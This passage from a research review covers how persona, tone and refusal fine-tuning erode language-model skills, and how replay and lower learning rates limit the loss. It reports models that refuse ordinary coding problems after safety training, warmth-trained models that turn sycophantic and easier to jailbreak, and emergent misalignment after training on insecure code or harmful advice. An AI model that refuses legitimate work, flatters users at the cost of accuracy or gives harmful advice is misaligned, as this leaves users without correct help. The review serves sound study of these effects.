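Changes in length, formatting and willingness to answer are not reliable measures of forgetting after behavioral training, because they are often its purpose, as when a developer trains a terse persona to give shorter answers. Apart from these habits, the skills most at risk in these studies are other languages, consistency over several turns, instruction following, and tasks that need a long or exact output, such as multi-step tool calls and reasoning traces. Mathematics and code are the next most at risk, with results that vary greatly between models. Factual knowledge on multiple-choice tests and the ability to use supplied text are usually safer, although the tool-planning result shows that a multiple-choice score can also collapse.

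This order probably holds for many behavioral datasets, because the vulnerable skills are ones missing from the training examples. A set of persona dialogues may well be in one language, with no tool calls or reasoning traces, like much of the domain data. CapTrack gives some direct support, since general instructions caused about as much forgetting as legal ones. If legal content had been the main cause, replacing it should have helped more.

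Missing or unfinished reasoning might also explain part of the arithmetic loss in Shi and colleagues' DeepSeek reasoning model. It would explain why ordinary conversations did as much harm as warm ones. Counting the valid reasoning traces in the model's answers would test this idea.

The size of the losses carries over less well. Thede and colleagues used 60,000 SFT examples, whereas a developer may teach a tone with a few hundred or a few thousand. A smaller run may change the model less, but it may also repeat one format more uniformly, and the reasoning-trace experiments produced losses with fewer than 3,000 examples. The losses also depend on the base model. The same legal training lowered instruction-following scores by 13.5% in Llama models and 2.1% in Qwen models, so an audit of one model family is a poor guide to how much training a persona would degrade another.

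## Studies of persona, tone and refusal fine-tuning

Training a model for one behavior can leave its test scores almost unchanged or cut its reasoning accuracy in half. Researchers have seen both outcomes with a few thousand examples, so a narrow goal and a small dataset do not guarantee a small loss. In most of these studies, researchers wanted to know whether a behavior makes a model unsafe or unreliable, and they included a capability test mainly to rule out general damage as the cause. That test is often MMLU alone, although Thede and colleagues found in their audit that knowledge scores can hold steady while other skills decline.

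### Malicious characters and incorrect advice

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to answer as a malicious, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character. GPT-5 wrote the training answers, 6,000 for each character in each of three areas: health, careers and car maintenance. Su and colleagues ran SFT for three epochs but do not state whether they used LoRA or full fine-tuning. For comparison, they also trained both models on an existing set of incorrect advice with no character attached.

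Training on the malicious character hardly changed MMLU scores, but training on incorrect advice lowered them across subject areas. Su and colleagues plot these changes without exact figures, so the size of the decline is unclear. Training on incorrect advice also produced almost no malice, so the models that misbehaved most largely kept their scores.

Su and colleagues conclude that the malicious training changed the models' disposition but not their knowledge. The training answers make this plausible. In one, about ankle pain after cold showers, the malicious character correctly suggests poor circulation or inflammation, then urges the user to ignore the pain and let it get worse. A model can learn to write like this while still relying on what it knows. Training data made up of incorrect advice, however, presents false statements as ordinary answers. A model can fit that data by answering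 falsely in general, which would lower its MMLU score and look like lost knowledge. Graham and colleagues' most degraded model was also trained on false answers, about food safety.

But the two datasets came from different sources, so false content may not be the only difference that matters. The hallucinating character would be a closer test, because GPT-5 also wrote its invented facts, but the MMLU comparison covers only the malicious character. Su and colleagues tested capabilities only with MMLU, so they may have missed losses in arithmetic, coding or foreign languages.

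### Playing other characters after fine-tuning

Training a model to behave one way might make it worse at playing any other character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* tests this in models with emergent misalignment, which give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on narrow harmful data. The researchers trained one copy of each of four models on insecure code and another on secure code. They used full fine-tuning for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and rank-32 LoRA for Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B. The insecure code trains a behavior, writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user, but both datasets also train the models in the domain of programming.

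Each model then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants. In each role it rated 30 moral questions from 0 to 5, ten times per question. The researchers measured consistency as the inverse of the average standard deviation across the ten repetitions. Consistency fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code and by 60% after secure code, meaning that repeated answers became roughly 4 and 2.5 times as variable, respectively.

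Most of the inconsistency therefore also appeared after harmless training on secure code, but insecure code produced more drastic reversals. GPT-4o's highest and lowest ratings for the same character and question differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases after insecure code, in 2 cases after secure code and in none before training. The share of ratings at either extreme, 0 or 5, rose from 19% before training to 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. GPT-4o showed a similar loss of consistency on a personality questionnaire, so the result does not depend on the moral questions.

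Two controls tested whether the models had become less capable overall. One was the small MMLU sample discussed earlier, which showed no detectable loss. In the other, GPT-4o had to look up a letter in a shuffled table and return the matching number. All three versions answered correctly 300 times out of 300. This shows that GPT-4o could still follow the questionnaire's answer format, but the task is so easy that a model could lose much of its ability to follow instructions and still pass.

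The same models did much worse when they wrote free text. GPT-4o rated the coherence of their answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100:

| Model | Method | Before training | Secure code | Insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Full | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | Full | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | LoRA | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | LoRA | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

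Qwen3-235B lost about half its coherence score after either kind of training, with no detectable change on MMLU. Some of the drop in coherence may reflect a change in the format of its answers. The researchers dropped a DeepSeek model from the study because, after the same training, it answered most of the open-ended questions with code. The table cannot be used to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, because the models, training platforms and learning rates all differ, but it does show that large losses can occur with LoRA.

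The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-397B and a smaller Qwen model on about 7,000 sound medical answers, using larger batches and a twentieth of the learning rate they had used for code. Consistency in role-play fell by 26% in both models, compared with 38% to 47% after the same kind of training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice. The medical answers did less harm than the code training, but the data had changed along with the settings, so the lower learning rate may not be the cause.

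### Warm and cold tones

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the largest study of tone, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer voice without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained four open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using LoRA at rank 8, and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for full fine-tuning of GPT-4o. Warmth rose steeply for two epochs and then leveled off, so they tested the models after the second epoch.

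All five models made more mistakes. Averaged across them, error rates rose by:

- 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions (MedQA)
- 8.4 points on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA)
- 5.4 points on requests to promote conspiracy theories
- 4.9 points on general trivia (TriviaQA)

The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of the questions, depending on the task. After statistical adjustment for task and model, the error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief.

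Standard benchmarks mostly did not reveal the problem. MMLU and GSM8K scores stayed about the same for all five models, except that Llama-3.1-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

The effect of sadness suggests that the warm models often had the right answer available, since a user's unhappiness can affect whether a model contradicts them but not what it knows about medicine. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly propose that warmth training changes how a model balances accuracy against other conversational aims. That explanation works less well for the 7.4-point increase on plain questions, where no user needed comforting. The warm answers were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the increase to 7.0 points.

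To separate the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning in general, Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the same responses rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), ran this control on Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, and the 2026 version adds GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling the original models to be warm in a system prompt also raised error rates, but by a smaller amount and less consistently. Since a prompt changes no weights, at least part of the increase in errors must come from the warm behavior itself.

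The cold control has two weaknesses. Cold training made GPT-4o unstable, so the researchers used a lower learning rate for the cold version than for the warm one. Direct, neutral answers may also be closer to how these models already write, so cold training may have needed a smaller change to the weights.

By contrast, Shi and colleagues' DeepSeek model lost as much arithmetic ability after fine-tuning on ordinary chats as after fine-tuning on warm ones. This result is compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' if the chats disrupted the DeepSeek model's reasoning traces, because the models Ibrahim and colleagues trained do not depend on such traces.

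The evidence on safety is mixed. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models. But Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers. They suspected that the training conversations were the cause, and rewrote them so that the assistant stays warm and calming toward disagreeable users. They report that this reduced jailbreaks in four models, so some of the loss of safety from warmth training may come from how developers build the dataset.

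### Refusal training and the safety tax

The largest measured losses come from teaching reasoning models to refuse. Training a model to reason often makes it more willing to answer harmful requests, so developers may add a round of safety training afterward. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the reasoning ability lost in this second step. They fully fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen-32B, for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses.

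There were two versions of the data. In one, every response was the same short thought, that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. The other came from SafeChain, an existing dataset in which the model reasons at length before responding. The tests were AIME (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (mathematics problems). All figures are percentages.

| Model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
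| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-32B, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Fine-tuning on short refusals lowered average accuracy by 31 points, to below its level before the model had any reasoning training. Fine-tuning on SafeChain lowered it by 7 points, but part of that drop is noise, because AIME has only 30 questions and three more wrong answers lower its score by ten points.

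SafeChain also improved safety much less. After training on it, the model still gave harmful answers to 31% of harmful requests, compared with under 1% after training on short refusals. For each point of reduction in harmful answers, the model lost about 0.5 points of accuracy with short refusals and about 0.25 with SafeChain. This ratio favors SafeChain, but nobody knows how much accuracy the model would have lost if it had been trained on SafeChain until harmful answers fell below 1%.

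Results on two other reasoning models show why both the GPQA score and the rate of harmful answers matter. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on SafeChain lowered its GPQA score by only one point, but reduced harmful answers only from 51% to 42%. The same training lowered LIMO-32B's score by eight points and did not reduce its harmful answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because the SafeChain responses were generated by a related DeepSeek model and so resembled the responses it already gave.

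A model that refuses a harmless question also scores zero on it, and this may account for much of the measured capability loss. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* repeated the short-refusal training and found that fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary coding problems. An existing test program had hidden these refusals because it began each answer for the model with words announcing a working script, which made refusal unlikely, and the model went on to produce code. The researchers suspect that this explains the high coding scores the SafeChain paper reported after safety training. The short-refusal data contain no harmless requests, so they don't teach a model when to answer. Counting refusals and empty reasoning traces on the mathematics and science tests would show how much of the 31-point loss has the same cause.

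*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several of the many methods researchers have since proposed to reduce the tax, including using safety data filtered from a reasoning model's own output and freezing the weights most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning traces can give a better balance of safety and reasoning. A short trace that examines the request is different from one fixed sentence repeated 1,000 times, which may explain why this finding seems to conflict with the table above.

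*SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. The model first learns to reason about safety, then trains on questions of moderate difficulty with rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier remedies reduce the loss but leave a slight one.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same behavior

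Very few studies have trained the same behavior with both full fine-tuning and LoRA and then tested other skills. The most direct is *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, which trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on the short-refusal data. Full fine-tuning ran for five epochs. LoRA ran for ten, at rank 1 and only in the feed-forward layers. After each epoch, the researchers tested the models on 310 harmful requests and on AIME, GPQA and two sets of coding problems.

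LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, but it kept reasoning close to the original level, while full fine-tuning clearly reduced accuracy. With LoRA, the 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on coding and the 8-billion-parameter model lost a little on AIME, while the smallest model improved slightly. Because the two methods reached similar safety, LoRA's advantage does not come from learning less of the behavior.

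The greater capability loss under full fine-tuning may come from the learning rate. Both methods used 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is a much more aggressive setting for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. The researchers did not test whether a lower rate would give full fine-tuning the better trade-off, as it did for mathematics in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*. Their experiment shows that a rank-1 adapter can teach refusal with little loss of general capability, but not that full fine-tuning must cause a large loss.

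LoRA's advantage also disappeared in one case. When the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without reasoning training, LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and three language-understanding tasks. They explain this with a linear model in which the old skill's loss after LoRA is at most about

C × (r − r′)/D.

Here, r is the adapter's rank, r′ is the rank that the new behavior needs, D is a measure of how many directions the old skill uses, and C is a constant. A skill spread over many directions can tolerate a rank that is slightly too high. The researchers argue that reasoning is such a skill and that following simple instructions is not, but they did not measure D for either. The chat model was also much smaller and had no reasoning trace for the refusals to replace.

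In the same linear model, full fine-tuning destroys the old skill completely. The new inputs include a little random noise in the directions that the old skill uses, so a model trained to convergence learns to ignore them. A short run on a real model may stop long before convergence.

Kuaishou also tried both methods on its game characters, according to the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report*. With LoRA, the model easily learned the form of the dialogues, such as how to mark actions and follow a character's profile, but it learned little about the game's fictional world. Raising the learning rate helped it learn more about that world but also made it overfit. Kuaishou chose full fine-tuning, so the collapse in tool calling described earlier happened to a fully fine-tuned model. A developer who only wants to change how a model speaks, without teaching it new facts, may not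 need to take the risk of full fine-tuning.

A much larger comparison measured how far a behavior spreads instead of which skills decline. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, usually with about 2,000 examples. They used full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 256, with many learning rates. For each run they measured how often the behavior appeared in the training domain (p) and in a different one (q), and they found that

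Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(p).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope b measures how strongly the behavior carries over. If b is 0.5 and a is 0, raising unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84% would raise unsafe cooking advice from 50% to 69%.

For unsafe advice in Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for LoRA at each rank differed from the slope for full fine-tuning by at most 0.13, so using a low rank did little to confine the behavior to the subject it was trained on. Training only the last three layers worked better, lowering the slope by a median of 0.28. But flattery spread fully to other subjects whichever layers the researchers trained. In the refusal experiments, adapters in the middle layers preserved reasoning better than those in later layers, so the best layers for containing a behavior may not be the best for protecting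 skills.

These runs provide little evidence about lost capabilities, and Mukherjee and colleagues excluded any test in which at least a quarter of the responses were incoherent or repetitive. But also testing the same runs on reasoning or coding would provide the missing learning-forgetting curves for a behavior.

### What separates cheap from costly training

The amount of training data explains little of the difference in capability loss between studies. Su and colleagues' models were trained on 18,000 malicious answers per domain and kept their MMLU scores. Ibrahim and colleagues' models were trained on about 7,300 warm answers and mostly kept their arithmetic ability. The s1.1-32B model was trained on 5,000 short refusals and lost half its reasoning accuracy. These totals count each example once per epoch.

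The learning rate may explain more. Huang and colleagues' refusal training used 5 × 10⁻⁵ with full fine-tuning, while Ibrahim and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ with LoRA on their open models. If LoRA needs ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, the refusal training's rate was effectively about fifty times as high. That figure is rough because the tenfold ratio comes from other models and data, but it is large enough that the whole difference should not be attributed to the behaviors themselves.

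Capability loss also depends on what the training examples have in common. The warm responses came equally from factual, creative, technical and advice conversations and kept the content of the original answers, so a model could fit them by changing its wording. The short refusals all began with the same thought and ended the same way, so a model could fit them by not reasoning. Training on SafeChain with the same learning rate, number of examples and number of epochs did less damage but also improved safety less. Twist and colleagues' chemistry experiments, which involved no refusals, support the same explanation because an empty reasoning block was enough to lower arithmetic scores.

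The choice of test complicates all of these comparisons. Training malicious characters appeared to do little damage on MMLU, where a model only has to choose among listed answers, while refusal training appeared to do much more on competition mathematics, where a model has to reason at length and gets the question wrong if it stops early. Su and colleagues' models might do badly on AIME, and the s1.1-32B model might have kept most of its MMLU score after refusal training.

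## Experiments with data mixing and replay

A training set of a thousand near-identical refusals contains no examples of anything else, so an obvious remedy is to add other material. Replay means mixing in text similar to what the model was trained on earlier. OpenAI used replay in 2022 to repair skills that declined while it was training GPT-3 to follow instructions.

### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

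In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 first on example responses and then by reinforcement learning, using a second model that predicted which responses people would prefer. This training targeted a much broader behavior than a persona. People strongly preferred the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3, but reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public benchmarks, a drop the researchers call an "alignment tax".

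To reduce the tax, they added a term for pretraining text to the quantity that training maximizes:

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x))] + γE[log π(z)]

Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's response and r is the response's predicted rating. The β term penalizes moving away from π_SFT, the model after supervised training. In the last term, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, so the total rises when the model predicts such text well. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every response, which doubled the training time.

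The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion weights, when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

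People's ratings of the responses barely changed, so the fine-tuned behavior did not suffer. However, the model only partly recovered its lost capabilities. Without worked examples in the prompt, its DROP score rose only from 13.1 to 15.2, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by raising β alone, to 100 times its usual value, in a model with 1.3 billion weights. The benchmark scores did not fully recover, and the predicted ratings fell sharply. A likely reason for the incomplete recovery is that the β penalty compares the two models only on customers' prompts, which may include little translation or reading comprehension. The timing of replay also matters, since pretraining text made up 10% of the mix in the supervised stage before reinforcement learning and did not prevent the later losses.

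### How little pretraining text is enough

OpenAI used a great deal of pretraining text, but much less can be enough. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* reports 1,500 full fine-tuning runs on base models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. The training data came from 12 domains, including scientific papers, emails and mathematics problems, and none of the runs targeted a behavior. Pretraining text made up between 0% and 5% of the mix. The study measured forgetting as loss on pretraining text, at the point in each run where the model did best on new text from the domain, and fitted this formula:

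loss after = loss before + A·D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens and p is the share of pretraining text. The other letters are constants fitted to each domain. In this formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + Bp times as large. For scientific papers, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so a 1% share of pretraining text has the same effect as making the model 6.4 times as large, and it divides the middle term by about 4. The same share divides that term by about 28 for the mathematics problems, which differ greatly from the pretraining text, and by about 2 for Wikipedia. The remaining increase, E, is about 0.05 in every domain. The researchers attribute it to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with.

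In one run, a 1% share of replay text came to about 600,000 tokens by the time the model reached its best checkpoint. Loss on the new domain hardly changed. But a developer cannot make the pool of replay text too small, because in a long run the model trains on the same passages many times, begins to memorize them, and forgets more of the rest.

Replay can even improve learning of the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), adding general text to instruction data lowered loss on the instructions as much as using 1.87 times as much instruction data would have. The equivalent multiplier was 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code.

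The 1% rule may not apply to a chat model that is fine-tuned to adopt a new persona. The rule describes average loss on pretraining text, which can stay low while a single skill declines. It also comes from experiments on base models, which had no chat abilities to lose. Most developers cannot follow the rule exactly anyway, because few companies publish their pretraining data.

### Next-token replay and KL replay

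Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested whether a model can supply its own replay text. They treat replay as a separate term in the loss:

L = L_new + λL_replay

L_new is the usual loss on the new training data, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The experiments compared two versions of L_replay. Next-token replay trains the model to predict the actual next token of the replay text. KL replay penalizes differences between the model's probabilities for every possible next token and those of a frozen copy of the original model. OpenAI's β term also penalized drift from an earlier model, but it measured drift on new prompts, while KL replay measures it on text that represents the old skills.

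To train a model to talk like a gruff sea captain, a developer might combine 32 responses in the captain's voice with eight replay passages in one training step. Marek and colleagues used this four-to-one ratio by default.

One of the captain's responses, about boiling an egg, begins with "Aye". If the original model gives that word a probability of 0.001, L_new at that position is −ln 0.001, or 6.9. The loss there falls to 0.7 once the probability reaches 0.5. L_new does not depend on how the model answers an arithmetic question.

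One of the replay passages is an arithmetic answer that the original model wrote, and the next token is the product of 17 and 6. Say the original model gave "102" a probability of 0.9, and captain training has lowered it to 0.6. Treating all other tokens as one alternative, the KL at this position is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23.

This contributes 2.3 when λ = 10, a value Marek and colleagues used for strong protection. The contribution falls to zero only when the probability of "102" returns to 0.9.

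Next-token replay trains toward the same target here on average. If the developer samples many continuations from the original model, about nine in ten will contain "102", so a probability of 0.9 gives the lowest average loss. But each passage contains only one sampled token at that position, which makes the training signal noisier than comparing all the probabilities.

Next-token replay and KL replay differ more when the replay text doesn't come from the original model. Suppose a passage contains "one hundred and two", and the original model gave "one" a probability of only 0.02. The next-token loss on that word is then 3.9, and training can lower it only by making the model more likely to write the number that way. The KL loss on the same passage is lowest at the original probabilities. At the first training step, when the model is still identical to the original, next-token replay therefore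 changes the weights and KL replay does not.

### Results on mathematics and code

In a small demonstration, Marek and colleagues taught a model with two million weights to add, reverse, sort and then add modulo 1,000, in sequence. With ordinary training, the model lost each earlier skill. When they instead had the model generate examples of the tasks it already knew before each new task, and added these to the training data, it no longer forgot them.

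They then pretrained a model with 205 million weights on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics, which is a domain rather than a behavior. With full fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well, but its loss on the web text rose. With LoRA, it learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning. It forgot least with KL replay, whether the replay text was real or generated by the model, and next-token replay was only slightly worse.

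The LoRA result contradicts the pattern that Biderman and colleagues found on code. Every method used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA. The low rate may explain why LoRA learned less, but not why it forgot more, since undertraining usually reduces forgetting. Each method had only one run, so this experiment is better evidence that LoRA can fail to protect a model than that it usually fails.

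In the experiment closest to ordinary practice, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data is not public, so they substituted either pretraining text from OLMo 3, a fully open model, or text that Llama generated when given only the marker that opens a document. Although Llama had been trained for chat, the text it generated resembled pretraining data, including the beginnings of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

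Ordinary fine-tuning lowered average accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and a test of common sense. KL replay almost entirely prevented this with either kind of text. Next-token replay on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because the model was learning a second new body of text along with the Verilog.

All three tests used multiple-choice questions, and the replay text resembled web pages and documents rather than conversations. The experiment therefore does not show whether this kind of replay would preserve tool calling, reasoning traces or consistency over a long chat.

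### When a model has no spare capacity

Replay cannot prevent forgetting if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a language model can store two to four bits per weight. A small model trained on a very large amount of text may use nearly all of this capacity, and must then overwrite stored information to learn more.

They tested this by pretraining two models, each with six million weights, and then fine-tuning them on Spanish with KL replay. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English. The one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, and changing λ only shifted the balance between the two. In related runs with strong replay, small or heavily trained models never reached the target loss on Spanish. Larger models forgot less when pretraining loss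 was equal, but adding replay reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did.

Some released models were trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, so this limit could matter in practice. It should matter less for a persona than for a new language. By the earlier estimate, 5,000 persona responses contain at most about 1.5 million bits. A model with one billion weights can store at least two billion bits, so even if it were full, it would have to overwrite less than 0.1% of its contents. Ordinary training may overwrite far more than necessary.

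### Why general data gives mixed results in chat models

These results seem to conflict with the audit by Thede and colleagues, in which general data helped some skills and harmed others. One difference is the training target, since the audit used SFT to train models to reproduce the answers in a public dataset. This resembles next-token replay on the OLMo text, where the added data was something new to learn.

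The choice of replay data also depends on the starting model. A base model's skills come from pretraining, so pretraining text closely matches what it might forget. A chat model also has habits from later training, such as calling tools and keeping track of a conversation, which web text rarely exercises. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a replay mixture aimed at this problem. Jupiter-N builds on Nemotron 3 Super, an open model whose later training data is public. The mixture includes some of the original instruction-following chats, along with responses and reasoning traces that the unmodified model generated. Generating replay data lets developers choose which skills to protect.

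However, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* that next-token replay on web text can help chat models considerably. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, using LoRA at rank 32. Each run used 1,000 examples of a single narrow task. One task, replying with empathy to a person in an emotional situation, was close to persona training. Others included simplifying text and writing headlines.

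The table gives averages over all five tasks and four model sizes. Forgetting is the drop in average score on six general tests. Learning is the increase in a score for how closely responses matched the reference answers, which started at about 81. The KL penalty applies to the new training data, not to the replay text.

| Training | Forgetting (points) | Learning (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA alone | 15.4 | 2.5 |
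| With one web passage per example | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| With a weak KL penalty | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| With both | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Replay removed about two-thirds of the forgetting with almost no reduction in learning, and combining it with the KL penalty worked even better. Tripling the number of web passages in the combined version reduced forgetting only slightly more, to 2.0 points. The averages do not show whether the empathy task followed the same pattern.

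Several differences might explain why web text helped here and hurt in the Verilog experiment. Riemer and colleagues' models forgot a lot without replay, so almost any varied text might have been better than none. Their tests included coding and IFEval, which a model can fail just because it has learned to give short answers. The web text may also have been closer to Qwen's pretraining data than the OLMo text was to Llama's. Comparing next-token and KL replay on the same model, with the same text and tests, would help separate these explanations.

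The studies also disagree about self-generated text. Riemer and colleagues tried it and found the samples too similar to make much difference. Marek and colleagues may have produced more varied samples by starting from a bare document marker. Generated examples did protect Narula and colleagues' base model. Before all three studies, *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) had proposed synthesizing replay data from the model about to be trained.

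### Whether the trained behavior weakens

Replay doesn't help a developer much if it also removes the new behavior. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) measured whether it does. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, with 5,400 examples in each area. They wanted the harmful behavior to stay within its own area, so they tested with both new questions from that area and unrelated general questions.

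Some runs included 5% harmless general chats, with answers from either the dataset or the original model. Others used a KL penalty on the new training data. The table shows the results averaged over the four areas, as percentages of responses.

| Training | Harmful, trained area | Harmful, general questions | Incoherent, general questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No protection | 35.7 | 18.8 | 18.1 |
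| 5% general chats, dataset's answers | 35.5 | 2.2 | 18.5 |
| 5% general chats, model's own answers | 36.6 | 1.9 | 14.5 |
| KL penalty on new data | 19.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

Adding general chats to the training data left the behavior at full strength in the area it was trained on and nearly eliminated it elsewhere. The KL penalty also kept the behavior from spreading to other areas, but it roughly halved the behavior in the trained area.

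Incoherence is the table's closest measure of lost capability. It was about 1% before training, and the KL penalty kept it near that level. Adding 5% of chats with the dataset's answers had no overall effect, and larger amounts made the general answers less coherent. Answers from the original model did not cause this problem. This again suggests that replay works better when it does not teach the model a different writing style. The study ran each setting only once and did not test a broad range of other skills.

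*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that a little general text can limit how far the effects of narrow training spread. After narrow training, a model's activations contain a bias that reveals the subject of the training data. Adding one passage of web text for every ten training examples greatly reduced this bias. Using fewer training examples also reduced it, but the models learned the intended facts less well.

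Confining a behavior to the subject it was trained on helps when the behavior is harmful, but it could be a drawback for a persona. If a sea captain persona is trained on cooking and travel while the replay data contains arithmetic questions answered in an ordinary voice, the model may learn to drop the captain's voice for arithmetic. A developer who wants the voice on every subject could describe the captain in the prompt of every persona example and omit the description from the replay data, so that the description signals which voice to use. Neither InstructGPT nor the harmful-advice experiments tested this, and a developer could not tell whether it had worked by rating the captain's voice on cooking questions alone.

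## Experiments with learning rate, regularization and training objective

Replay needs extra text and computation. Developers can also change how they train on the new data, most simply by lowering the learning rate.

### A smaller learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models on two domains rather than on behaviors in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* (2025, published at ICLR 2026). The MedCalc dataset has about 10,100 training examples in which the model reads a patient note and calculates a clinical score. ESCI has 49,000 in which the model judges how well a product matches a shopper's search. They kept the checkpoint with the best domain score from each run, then averaged its scores on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval, leaving out any test on which the original model scored below 50%.

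At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, three models with three to four billion weights averaged 55.8% on MedCalc and 38.1% on the general tests. At 10⁻⁶, their MedCalc average was 2.4 points lower, at 53.4%, but their average on the general tests was 31 points higher, at 69.2%. Gemma3-4B, however, scored slightly higher on MedCalc at the lower rate.

Training at a lower learning rate takes longer. These runs lasted 20 epochs, and Gemma's MedCalc score at the lower rate peaked around the twelfth. The best rate also depends on the model and data. When Lin and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 395,000 mathematics problems, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ gave the best trade-off, and a tenth of that rate limited improvement in mathematics.

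Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. In one comparison on tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points across a set of general tests. On chemistry questions, choosing the settings by the new-task score alone gained 2.2 points on that task and lost 7.1 elsewhere. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the damaging runs from the harmless ones, so a developer has to test general skills directly. A few tests may be enough, since MMLU, a mathematics test and a test of refusing harmful prompts led to the same choice of settings as the full suite of nine skill categories.

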